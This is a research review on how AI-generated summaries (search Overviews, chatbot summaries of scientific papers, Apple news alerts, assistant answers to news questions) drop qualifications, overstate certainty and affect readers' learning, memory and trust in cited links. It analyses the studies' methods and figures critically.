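Links are also easier to follow at the Post because they lead to other pages of the same site, with a familiar layout and, for subscribers, no new paywall. A link in an Overview may lead to a site the reader has never heard of. The Post showed up to five cited articles above the results, while Google highlighted at most three on a desktop computer and might show none on a phone until the reader tapped "Show more".

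Each extra search at the Post gave readers another chance to open one of its articles, but Lee and colleagues point out that follow-up searches on Google may keep people there without sending more readers to publishers.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. An experiment could do so by varying only the number and position of the links while keeping the questions and answers the same. The Post's results show that people can read an AI answer and still open its sources, but not which feature of the page or its readers led them to do so.

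### What a missing click can mean

The 1% figure does not prove that Overviews give people a false sense of understanding. Pew recorded which addresses people visited and when, but not why, and a person may close the browser after reading an Overview for several reasons.

The data don't distinguish between several kinds of reader. Some got what they needed. If someone wants to know when a shop closes and the Overview gives the right time, opening the shop's website adds nothing. Others may have found the Overview useless and given up or asked a friend. Some already knew most of the answer and wanted a reminder. And some surely came away with a mistaken belief and too much confidence.

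Clicks are an equally ambiguous sign that readers are checking the source. Lee and colleagues note that readers may open an article to verify the answer, to fill a gap in it or to get more detail. Links might also reassure people who never follow them.

About 4.1% of claims in Overviews conflicted with a cited page or rested on pages that disagreed, and 73% of searches with an Overview ended without a visit to another site. If a reader needs one claim from an Overview and is no more likely to click when that claim is wrong, both happen in about 3 searches in 100 (0.041 × 0.73). This estimate is rough because it combines trending searches with the everyday searches of a different group of people. It also counts opportunities to be misled, and some readers will notice the problem without clicking.

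Three in 100 is a low rate, but across billions of searches it would still mean a very large number of uncorrected errors.

To find out how many readers have an illusion of clarity, researchers would have to ask people what they now believe and how sure they are, then compare the answers with the sources. A browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's could do this by hiding the Overview for half of its users and occasionally showing a short question after a search.

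## Summaries of research and news that drop the qualifications

Xu and colleagues checked AI Overviews, but not for omitted conditions. Leaving out a condition usually makes a text easier to read. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of a chatbot changing "The treatment was effective in this study" to "The treatment is effective".

The second sentence has four words instead of seven, and it answers the question a patient is likely to ask. But it leaves out "was," which tied the result to something that happened once, and "in this study," which tied it to the people who took part. As a result, it seems to apply to everyone with the illness, including people who are older or sicker than the participants. It may be true of them, but the reader can't tell that the researchers never tested it on them.

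One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without changing their body mass index. A summary generated by Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the unchanged body mass index, and it described the drug as safe although the abstract's conclusion did not mention safety.

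### How often models broadened a finding

The dulaglutide summary is one of 4,900 that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected from ten models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Most summarized one of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They counted an overgeneralization when a summary had a broad conclusion and its source did not. A third researcher classified 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with their classifications.

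Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had one more often, and usually more often still when the request told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
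| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Overall, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The request may instead have produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad sentence, and one such sentence was enough for a summary to count as broad.

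For the full articles, the researchers could also compare the models' summaries with those experts had written of the same 100 articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Utrecht University describes this as "nearly five times as likely", but odds exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, 4.85 times the odds would mean about 68% of the models' summaries did, or a little over twice as many. The comparison included no Claude model, although the Claude models had stayed closest to the abstracts.

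The measure classifies summaries by their wording, regardless of how much harm the wording does. A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it changed "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them, though few coffee drinkers would take the two differently. A summary that turned a procedure that was "safe and could be performed successfully" into a "safe and effective treatment option" counted equally. The highest rate, 73%, is therefore not the share of summaries that would seriously mislead someone.

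### What tests in 2026 found

Those models are now old. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones for a related fault, changing how certain a claim sounds. They asked models to rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for The New York Times. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical person's did, although people disagreed with each other a good deal.

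| Model | Rewrites that sounded more certain | Rewrites that sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

So some models still tend to overstate, while GPT-5.4 erred more often toward caution. But this depends on the task. When paraphrasing sentences from radiology reports, all three models, including GPT-5.4, raised the certainty more often than they lowered it. In one paraphrase, the small model Qwen3 presented a lung disease as the explanation for what the X-ray showed, though the report had given it only as a possible explanation.

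Belem and colleagues also had five smaller models work on 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to what people use chatbots for. The models made 11% to 23% of the claims sound more certain and far fewer sound less certain. The researchers consider these figures preliminary because they have not checked this version of the test against human judgments.

When Belem and colleagues told models in the newspaper task to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty, the share of rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. This result did not repeat the finding that asking for accuracy backfires. The instruction about certainty mostly evened out the errors, so models understated certainty about as often as they overstated it. That helps on average, but a reader with one summary still can't tell whether it overstates or understates.

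Other advice from 2025 looks just as uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude, but Claude Haiku 4.5 altered the certainty of 74.8% of its newspaper rewrites, nearly the highest rate in the later study. They also recommended a low "temperature", which makes a model's wording less random, because it was associated with fewer broad conclusions. But Belem and colleagues found more distortion at the lowest temperature. The two teams measured different things, so both results may be correct.

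Errors can also build up when models repeatedly rewrite the same text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

### Apple's news alerts

A headline is already a summary, so software that shortens it further has few spare words to cut. In late 2024, some iPhones began to show AI summaries of notifications, including alerts from news apps. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes one on his blog that read "Netanyahu arrested". The original New York Times headline was about a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The summary reported an arrest when a court had only ordered one.

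Other alerts were simply false. One told BBC readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. According to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*, another named Luke Littler the winner of a darts final he had not yet played.

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update clarifying the role of AI. Critics said a label was not enough because the false headlines appeared beside news organizations' logos. Later that month, Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted them to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, though human editors do not meet that standard either.

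Apple brought the summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. Users could choose them for each category of app, and the text appeared in italics with a note that Apple's AI had written it (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). People who switched them on for news saw a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). The feature stayed in the finished iOS 26. Apple released a new generation of its AI system in September 2026 (MacDailyNews, *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant*, 2026), so the errors of 2024 are poor evidence of how the alerts perform now.

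The known cases are not good evidence of how often the alerts went wrong, because nobody counted the correct ones. They are also the errors that were easiest to spot. Journalists notice when an alert under their logo falsely reports that a famous suspect shot himself, but an alert that dropped "police believe" from a headline would probably have attracted no complaint.

### The broadcasters' audit

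*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC, gives a more systematic count. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences and ranged from "Is Türkiye in the EU?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster.

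Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, but not all of these problems were factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants.

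Of these problems, missing context is the closest to a dropped qualification. Copilot gave the shortest answers and had the highest rate of context problems, at 23%, compared with about 10% for each of the others. This suggests that an answer needs some length to be complete.

When asked how many people had died in the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity cited a range of 10,000 to 100,000 and added that the figures were unconfirmed. They came from a forecast made just after the earthquake, which gave a 35% probability that the toll would fall in that range. Calling them unconfirmed wrongly suggested that they were a death toll awaiting confirmation.

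The audit has some weaknesses. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, and their own journalists did the rating. The broadcasters also asked each assistant to use their material where possible. Most users don't ask for this, and it created extra opportunities for sourcing errors. Nobody rated ordinary news reports by the same criteria, so it is unclear how much better a human journalist would have scored.

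The EBU and BBC do not appear to have repeated the audit in 2026. The best evidence of a trend comes from the BBC, which compared its own share of the data with a similar test from December 2024. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant context problems fell from 22% to 13%. The companies have released new models since, so the 2025 figures probably overstate the present error rate.

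### What a reader can notice

Readers may notice an invented fact because it conflicts with what they know, with another headline or with the rest of the text. In the audit, for example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. A missing caveat creates no such conflict. Someone who reads "The treatment is effective" cannot tell from the sentence that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

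To learn what a summary left out, a reader has to go to the source and find the relevant part. Journalists in the audit reported that checking one answer could take several hours. A missing condition is also harder to look up than a date, because the reader doesn't know what to search for.

A number in a summary sometimes gives readers a faint clue that a qualification is missing. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that researchers had analyzed 219 extreme weather events in 2024 and that climate change had intensified 25 of them, or about 11%. According to the source, the researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. An attentive reader might wonder about the other 194 events, but would probably assume, wrongly, that climate change had not affected them. Dropping a qualification can also make a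 strong result look weak, as it did here, rather than exaggerate it.

Readers may prefer summaries that leave out detail. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with a scientific background favored a model's simplified summaries for ease of understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. Some of the simplifications had replaced technical terms such as "NP-hard" with less precise phrases.

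#### Whether the missing words change beliefs

The evidence on this is thin. In the most direct test, reported in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees each read 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Some findings were in the plain present tense ("statins reduce the risk"), some were in the past tense, and some included "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people).

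On average, respondents, who included two chatbots, rated the present-tense versions 0.36 points higher than the past-tense ones and 0.30 points higher than the hedged ones. The difference between present and past tense was about half a point larger among psychologists than among laypeople, and Peters and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople did not distinguish between the two. Laypeople also thought the present-tense findings applied more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

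If laypeople generalize from "was effective" almost as readily as from "is effective", a summary that keeps the past tense protects them little more than one that changes it to the present. A more explicit limit, such as "in 60 men under 40", might work better, though the experiment did not test one. Participants also rated single sentences, and their ratings may partly reflect how broad a sentence sounded rather than what they believed. It would be more informative to show participants whole summaries and then ask what they would do.

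Clinicians seem to respond to wording. Medical researchers say an abstract has "spin" when it makes results look better than the study supports. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians read abstracts of cancer trials with or without spin. Spin made them rate the treatment as more beneficial, but it also made them more interested in reading the full article. Overstated text may therefore not simply end people's curiosity, and a striking claim may sometimes send them to the source, although stated interest is not the same as reading.

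### People exaggerate too

The physiotherapy review found spin in the abstracts of 97% of the trials it examined. *Reporting Bias Is Highly Prevalent in Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* found it in 51 of 57 abstracts about a knee operation, and *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* found it in 51.9% of reviews in three leading journals of hand and arm surgery. The rates vary partly because, as *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out, it is hard to say where a favorable account becomes misleading.

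Newspapers also exaggerate research findings, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 30% of findings were stated more strongly in the media. When they applied their own test to news stories that people had written about the 397 findings, the stories were either more or less certain than the original in 23.9% of cases, compared with 39.5% to 75.3% for the models. The comparison is loose, because the journalists had more than a single sentence to work from and were not trying to rewrite it.

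A model's summary may therefore be no worse than what many people would otherwise read, such as a press release. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with the experts at NEJM Journal Watch, who write for other doctors and set a demanding standard. They did not compare the models with press releases, though they note that university press officers have more reason to hype a result. People who would otherwise have read the paper can miss a good deal by reading a chatbot's summary instead.

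Human and machine exaggeration can also add up. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already had a broad conclusion. A model could summarize them faithfully and still pass on any overstatement by the authors. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study used one model and one publisher's journals. But chatbots often cannot get past a paywall, and then they can summarize only the abstract, where authors tend to put their case most strongly.

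## What people learn and remember from AI summaries

A summary that leaves out a lot can still teach people more than they would have learned without it, because many would never have finished the original. The evidence is mixed. In two experiments, people remembered more facts from AI-written history than from human-written history, but in seven others, people who had learned from AI wrote poorer advice than people who had searched the web.

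### History lessons from ChatGPT

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested people on episodes of American history that few of them would know well. In the first experiment, 193 people read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when around 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. Some read a ChatGPT summary, and the others read an online post by experts at the University of Washington. Everyone then answered factual questions about the strike.

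People who read the AI summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than those who read the experts' post. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the average summary reader would have scored higher than about 68% of those who read the post.

However, ChatGPT had a large advantage. To make sure that both texts covered the same facts, Karell and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write five questions based on the experts' post. They then gave the questions and answers to a separate ChatGPT session and asked it for a summary that would let readers answer the questions. The experts wrote their post without knowing what the test would be.

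The second experiment made a fairer comparison. About 1,900 people, chosen to resemble the US population, read about the strike and about the Third World Liberation Front, a student coalition whose protests led many universities to create ethnic studies departments. This time the human-written texts came from Wikipedia, and the researchers edited them to the same length as the AI summaries. Every version contained the answers to all the questions. The difference was again 0.48 standard deviations. However, ChatGPT still drafted the questions, mostly from texts it had written, so they may have favored facts that stood out in AI summaries.

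Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference to their scores. People who read AI versions with a conservative or liberal bias also scored higher than the Wikipedia readers, so someone can do well on such a quiz after reading a one-sided account.

The AI summaries had shorter sentences and scored better on two standard measures of readability. This may explain the result, although the researchers had too few texts to test it. In the research on popular science, easy texts made people overconfident. In this study, the easier text apparently taught people more, so readers who feel that a clear summary has taught them something may be right. But the participants answered the questions immediately after reading, and may not have remembered the facts a week later.

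### Advice after a chatbot or a web search

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) studied what people can do with what they learn from AI summaries or ordinary web links. In seven experiments, 10,462 participants used one or the other to learn about practical subjects such as gardening, health and avoiding scams, then wrote advice based on what they had learned.

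Melumad reports in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025) that people who used ChatGPT felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice than people who used Google. Both groups could use their tool for as long as they liked. The ChatGPT users' advice was shorter and more generic, and it contained fewer facts. It also varied less from person to person, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*.

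Depth of knowledge is hard to measure directly, so Melumad and Yun inferred it from these reports and from the advice. They also asked 1,501 other people to rate the advice without telling them how the writers had learned about the subject. The raters found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

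#### When both groups saw the same facts

To test whether people who used Google had simply found better information, Melumad and Yun gave some groups the same core facts, either as a single AI summary or as a set of links. People who read the summary still showed shallower knowledge.

Melumad and Yun attribute this to the work that links require. People have to open several pages, decide which points matter and fit them together, which helps them build their own knowledge. A summary does that work for them. Yun told New Mexico State University's newsroom that AI systems "don't just find information, they pre-package it".

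The advice may also make the gap in knowledge look larger than it was, because the AI users put less effort into writing and some of them may have known more than they wrote. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that their payment did not depend on the quality of the advice, so they had little reason to try harder. Paying people for each correct fact would give a better idea of how much they knew.

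Experiments with this many participants can detect small differences. The results are good evidence that links help people produce better advice, but the difference may be small for any one reader.

### Whether the two results conflict

The experiments differ in nearly everything except the AI summary:

| | Karell and colleagues | Melumad and Yun |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Two historical events | Practical topics such as gardening |
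| Alternative to the AI summary | One text written by people | Web search or a set of links |
| Test | Factual questions right after reading | Advice in the participant's own words |
| Better result with | The AI summary | The web |

Both results can be true, because knowing a fact is different from knowing how to use it. A clear summary may be better than one Wikipedia article for learning when a strike began, while several gardening sites may be better than a summary for learning what to do about a sick plant. Karell and colleagues themselves call for research that measures more than immediate recall.

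It is unclear which difference matters most. If the type of test explains the results, people who read a summary should do better than web users on a factual quiz but write worse advice. If the number of sources explains them, web users should do better on both. An experiment could settle this by having people read one summary, one article or several articles, then giving everyone both tests.

The better result for the web also depends on people reading several sources, but Pew's records of Google searches suggest that people often open none. Melumad and Yun's participants were assigned to learn about a subject, so they probably searched more thoroughly than most people do. Karell's comparison is more realistic for someone who would otherwise read one page or none.

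### Summaries that change what people remember seeing

Karell's summaries were accurate on the facts in the quiz. A wrong summary can affect even what people remember of something they saw for themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied this with two short animated videos of a red car hitting a pedestrian. The videos differed only in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign.

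The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words. Each model summarized each video five times. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added things not in the video, such as extra vehicles. Each contained seven to 21 mistakes.

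These results are very poor, but they come from one prompt and two animated clips, and Flash-Lite is a small model built for speed and low cost. Describing a video is also a different task from summarizing an article, so the results don't indicate how often written summaries contain errors.

#### The stop sign experiment

In the second part of the study, people watched one of the videos and returned 24 to 48 hours later. They read a summary and then took a memory test with 12 two-choice questions, one of which asked whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. Of the 331 people who finished, 328 passed the attention checks.

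People answered this question correctly 83.6% of the time when their summary named the right sign, compared with 44.8% when it named the wrong one. The odds of a correct answer were about six times as high with the accurate summary. Participants remembered some other details well. For example, 96.6% knew whether the scene took place during the day or at night.

A simple model helps to interpret the gap. Suppose that a share r of people remember the sign and trust their memory, a share f go along with whatever the summary says, and a share g guess. If these shares are the same in both groups, then

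r + f + g/2 = 0.836 with an accurate summary

r + g/2 = 0.448 with a misleading summary

Subtracting the second line from the first gives f = 0.388. Since the three shares add up to 1, g is about 0.33 and r about 0.28. On these assumptions, roughly 39% of people gave the summary's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Some of the 39% may never have noticed the sign, or may have forgotten it by the next day, and then relied on the only information they had. Others may have remembered the sign but trusted the text more. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the summary erased a correct memory. A third group, given a summary that did not mention the sign, would show how many people still remembered it. The cause makes little difference to a witness's testimony, which includes the wrong detail either way.

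The experiment also did not test the models' most serious mistake, which was leaving out a collision. The researchers instead edited the AI summaries to swap one road sign for the other, a specific and plausible error. People can easily confuse two road signs, but they may be much less likely to forget a collision because a summary omits it.

#### Whether a human-written summary would do the same

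A false detail in a summary would probably mislead readers just as often if a person had written it. Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Both groups accepted the false detail about equally often, and participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either. However, AI wrote all the summaries, so the comparison tested the effect of people's beliefs about the author, not the effect of human writing.

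Older research fills that gap. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues published experiments with 1,242 participants, who saw slides of a car accident and then received true or false information about it. In some cases the researchers swapped a stop sign for a yield sign, as Sim and colleagues did nearly fifty years later. False information made people less accurate, particularly when they received it just before the test. Participants in the new experiment also read the summary just before the test, so a longer delay might have produced a smaller effect.

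PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than people who received honest information or none, but the difference was not statistically significant. A chatbot that slipped false details into a conversation had a stronger effect, but the people who talked to it were also the least confident in their memories.

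These results matter most when someone reviews a summary of an event they attended, such as a meeting. If the summary influences the reviewer's memory, reading it lowers their chance of detecting an error (d in the rule for when checking is worthwhile). Attendees seem well placed to catch mistakes, and organizations often rely on them to do so. Writing down a few notes before opening the summary would give the reviewer something independent to compare it with.

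### Judging news after the AI is gone

A reader may also hope to learn a skill from AI, such as recognizing false news. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. Participants attended three online sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

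The chatbot used GPT-4o and web search to argue for the correct answer. Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average while they had its help. This was close to a best case, because the researchers had removed the six items, out of 55, that the AI misjudged. Participants who began with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who began with the right one almost always kept it.

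The results without AI depend on when the researchers measured them:

| Accuracy without AI | Change from the first session to the last |
|---|---|
| On new items just after using the chatbot | 15.3 points lower |
| At the start of the session, before using it | 6.8 points lower (not significant) |

The first result amounts to about three more mistakes in every 20 items. Nearly all of the decline in accuracy came from fake items, which people increasingly mistook for real ones, while accuracy on real items was stable.

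The 15-point drop is measured from the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot, and not from "before the study started", as MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says. Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill. The 95% confidence interval for the change in that measure runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so it is compatible with a serious decline or with none.

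The study also had no group that did the same task without AI, so it cannot rule out that people were bored by the third session or that later items were harder. Rani and colleagues suggest that dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue caused at least part of the decline just after people used it. The study provides little evidence that the conversations taught people to spot fake news, but it does not establish that AI made them worse at it.

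### Feeling that one has learned

To test the illusion of clarity directly, researchers need to know how much people think they have learned and how much they have actually learned. Suppose that people predict their score on a quiz before taking it. If F is the predicted score and T the actual score, a summary produces a stronger illusion than its source when

F − T after the summary > F − T after the source

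Karell and colleagues' quiz measured only T. Several other studies have measured something close to both, with mixed results.

In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who used AI felt they had learned less than people who searched the web, and they gave worse advice. That their self-ratings were lower too is evidence against a strong illusion. It does not rule one out, because self-ratings and ratings of advice are on different scales, so people's sense of what they had learned may have fallen by less than their actual knowledge. The web users may also have overrated themselves, since earlier experiments found that searching online inflates people's confidence in their ability to explain things.

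One result in the MIT study looks more like an illusion. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants (27%) as people who came to believe that the AI was teaching them to detect false news. Average accuracy without AI fell over the same period, but that average covers all 67 participants, so it does not show that these 18 got worse. The categories are also rather loose. The paper quotes one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing skepticism and growing dependence.

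*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but scored lower on tests than students who used traditional methods. A student could easily mistake feeling engaged for feeling that they understand the material.

The test of Paper Plain came closest to the comparison in the formula. Readers felt they understood much more, but their scores on a limited set of questions barely changed. The video experiment by Møller and colleagues also compared confidence with accuracy, but it measured confidence in particular answers rather than in understanding of a subject.

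One reason for the mixed results may be that people judge their learning partly by how hard they worked. Someone who has read a single chatbot reply knows they have not done much research, but a reader who has worked through a scientific paper with summaries beside it has made an effort and may therefore think they understand the whole paper.

Melumad and Yun's results also suggest that people can stop researching early even without an illusion of clarity. Participants who used the chatbot could have asked it more questions, but they moved on to writing their advice even though they felt they had learned less than web users felt they had. They got no reward for better advice, so stopping may have been a sensible way to save time. A gardener trying to save their own tomatoes would have more reason to keep reading.

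## Source links and supporting passages as remedies

Automatic summaries usually link to their sources, and companies often present these links as a safeguard. Elsevier did so after its AI text misreported the number of samples in a study of British atomic tests. A link can help readers who follow it and find a mistake, but it may also reassure people who never click, because an answer with sources looks as if somebody has already checked it. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

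### Links that make an answer look reliable

In early 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 people in the United States the answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed, and the researchers combined the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another group of 814 saw the same text without them.

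The links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect that is less than a tenth of the usual spread in the scores. They also made people slightly more willing to share the answers with a friend. Trust rose more among people without a college degree.

For each person in the group with links, Li and Aral also picked three of seven answers at random and replaced one link in each with a link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. The estimate for irrelevant pages alone is much less precise, and the fall there could have been larger than the 0.09 points that links had added.

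Aral and colleagues later wrote that links increased trust "even when those links and citations were incorrect or hallucinated". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that people did not react to one bad link among several good ones, because the researchers never showed anyone an answer with every link replaced.

One error came from Google itself rather than from the researchers. Google's answer about how governments fight inflation recommended more spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened the article could have spotted the confusion from its title, yet this was one of only three questions on which links significantly raised trust.

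People who were shown links spent an average of about six seconds longer per question, mostly because of the first few questions, so some may have tried to check. But they had little reason to, since their payment was fixed and they only had to say how the text seemed to them. The experiment therefore shows that links can make a text look more reliable, but not that they lead people to accept more errors.

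### Links that help people reject wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured which AI answers people accepted. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study had answered these questions correctly. An imaginary AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither.

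| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding links to a bare answer made people 10 points less likely to accept it when it was wrong and 6 points more likely to accept it when it was right. But AI search tools rarely give a bare answer, and when Theta also provided an explanation, the links reduced agreement with wrong answers by only 6 points. With both, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as with neither, because the links roughly offset the harm done by the explanation.

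AI tools still have reason to include explanations. Adding an explanation to the links gained 6.5 points when Theta was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong. By the earlier break-even formula, the explanation is worth having unless the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time, and few people would keep using a tool that was wrong that often.

Here too, adding links to Theta's bare answers raised people's confidence in their own final answers, by 0.95 points out of 7 when Theta was right and by 0.51 when it was wrong. Some of the increase when Theta was wrong was justified, because more people had rejected its answer and got the question right.

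#### What clicking achieved

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked one on every question that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links. People who ignored the links did no worse than people who had none, which counts against the idea that links make readers more likely to accept errors. The comparison is rough, though, because participants chose whether to click.

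More surprisingly, people who opened a source still got the answer wrong 63% of the time. The sources were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues found them mostly accurate. Some participants probably opened a page and could not find the fact they needed. The links for the question about Brazil, for example, led to whole pages such as the CIA's profile of the country.

The researchers had first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant accepted an answer about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked the sources and realized that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong. These participants checked sources in about 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People evidently check more when a researcher is watching, so a small laboratory test could make links look more useful than they are.

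#### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

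This gap is more than twice as large as the gap that links produced when shown with an explanation, and readers can notice a contradiction without clicking anything. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. However, the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Most readers still accepted the answer, much like the students who missed contradictions in Glenberg's experiments. Nine of the twelve wrong explanations also had no contradiction to highlight.

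### Why an explanation should be easy to verify

Theta's explanations made both right and wrong answers more persuasive. Fok and Weld (2023) offer a reason in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves someone's decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that it largely doesn't matter whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer.

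In their main example, an AI predicts whether a maze has a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. If the AI gives only a "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. But if the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a route is much faster than finding one, so the AI can save people time even if it makes more mistakes than they do.

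Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 comparisons from earlier studies, looking for cases in which a person and an AI did better together than either did alone. They found five clear cases, and judged that the explanation had let people verify the answer in all five. In three others, people and AI also did better together, but they did so even without explanations. Most of the remaining explanations showed which features had influenced the AI, for example by highlighting the words that made a review seem fake. Such highlighting doesn't tell people whether the review is fake.

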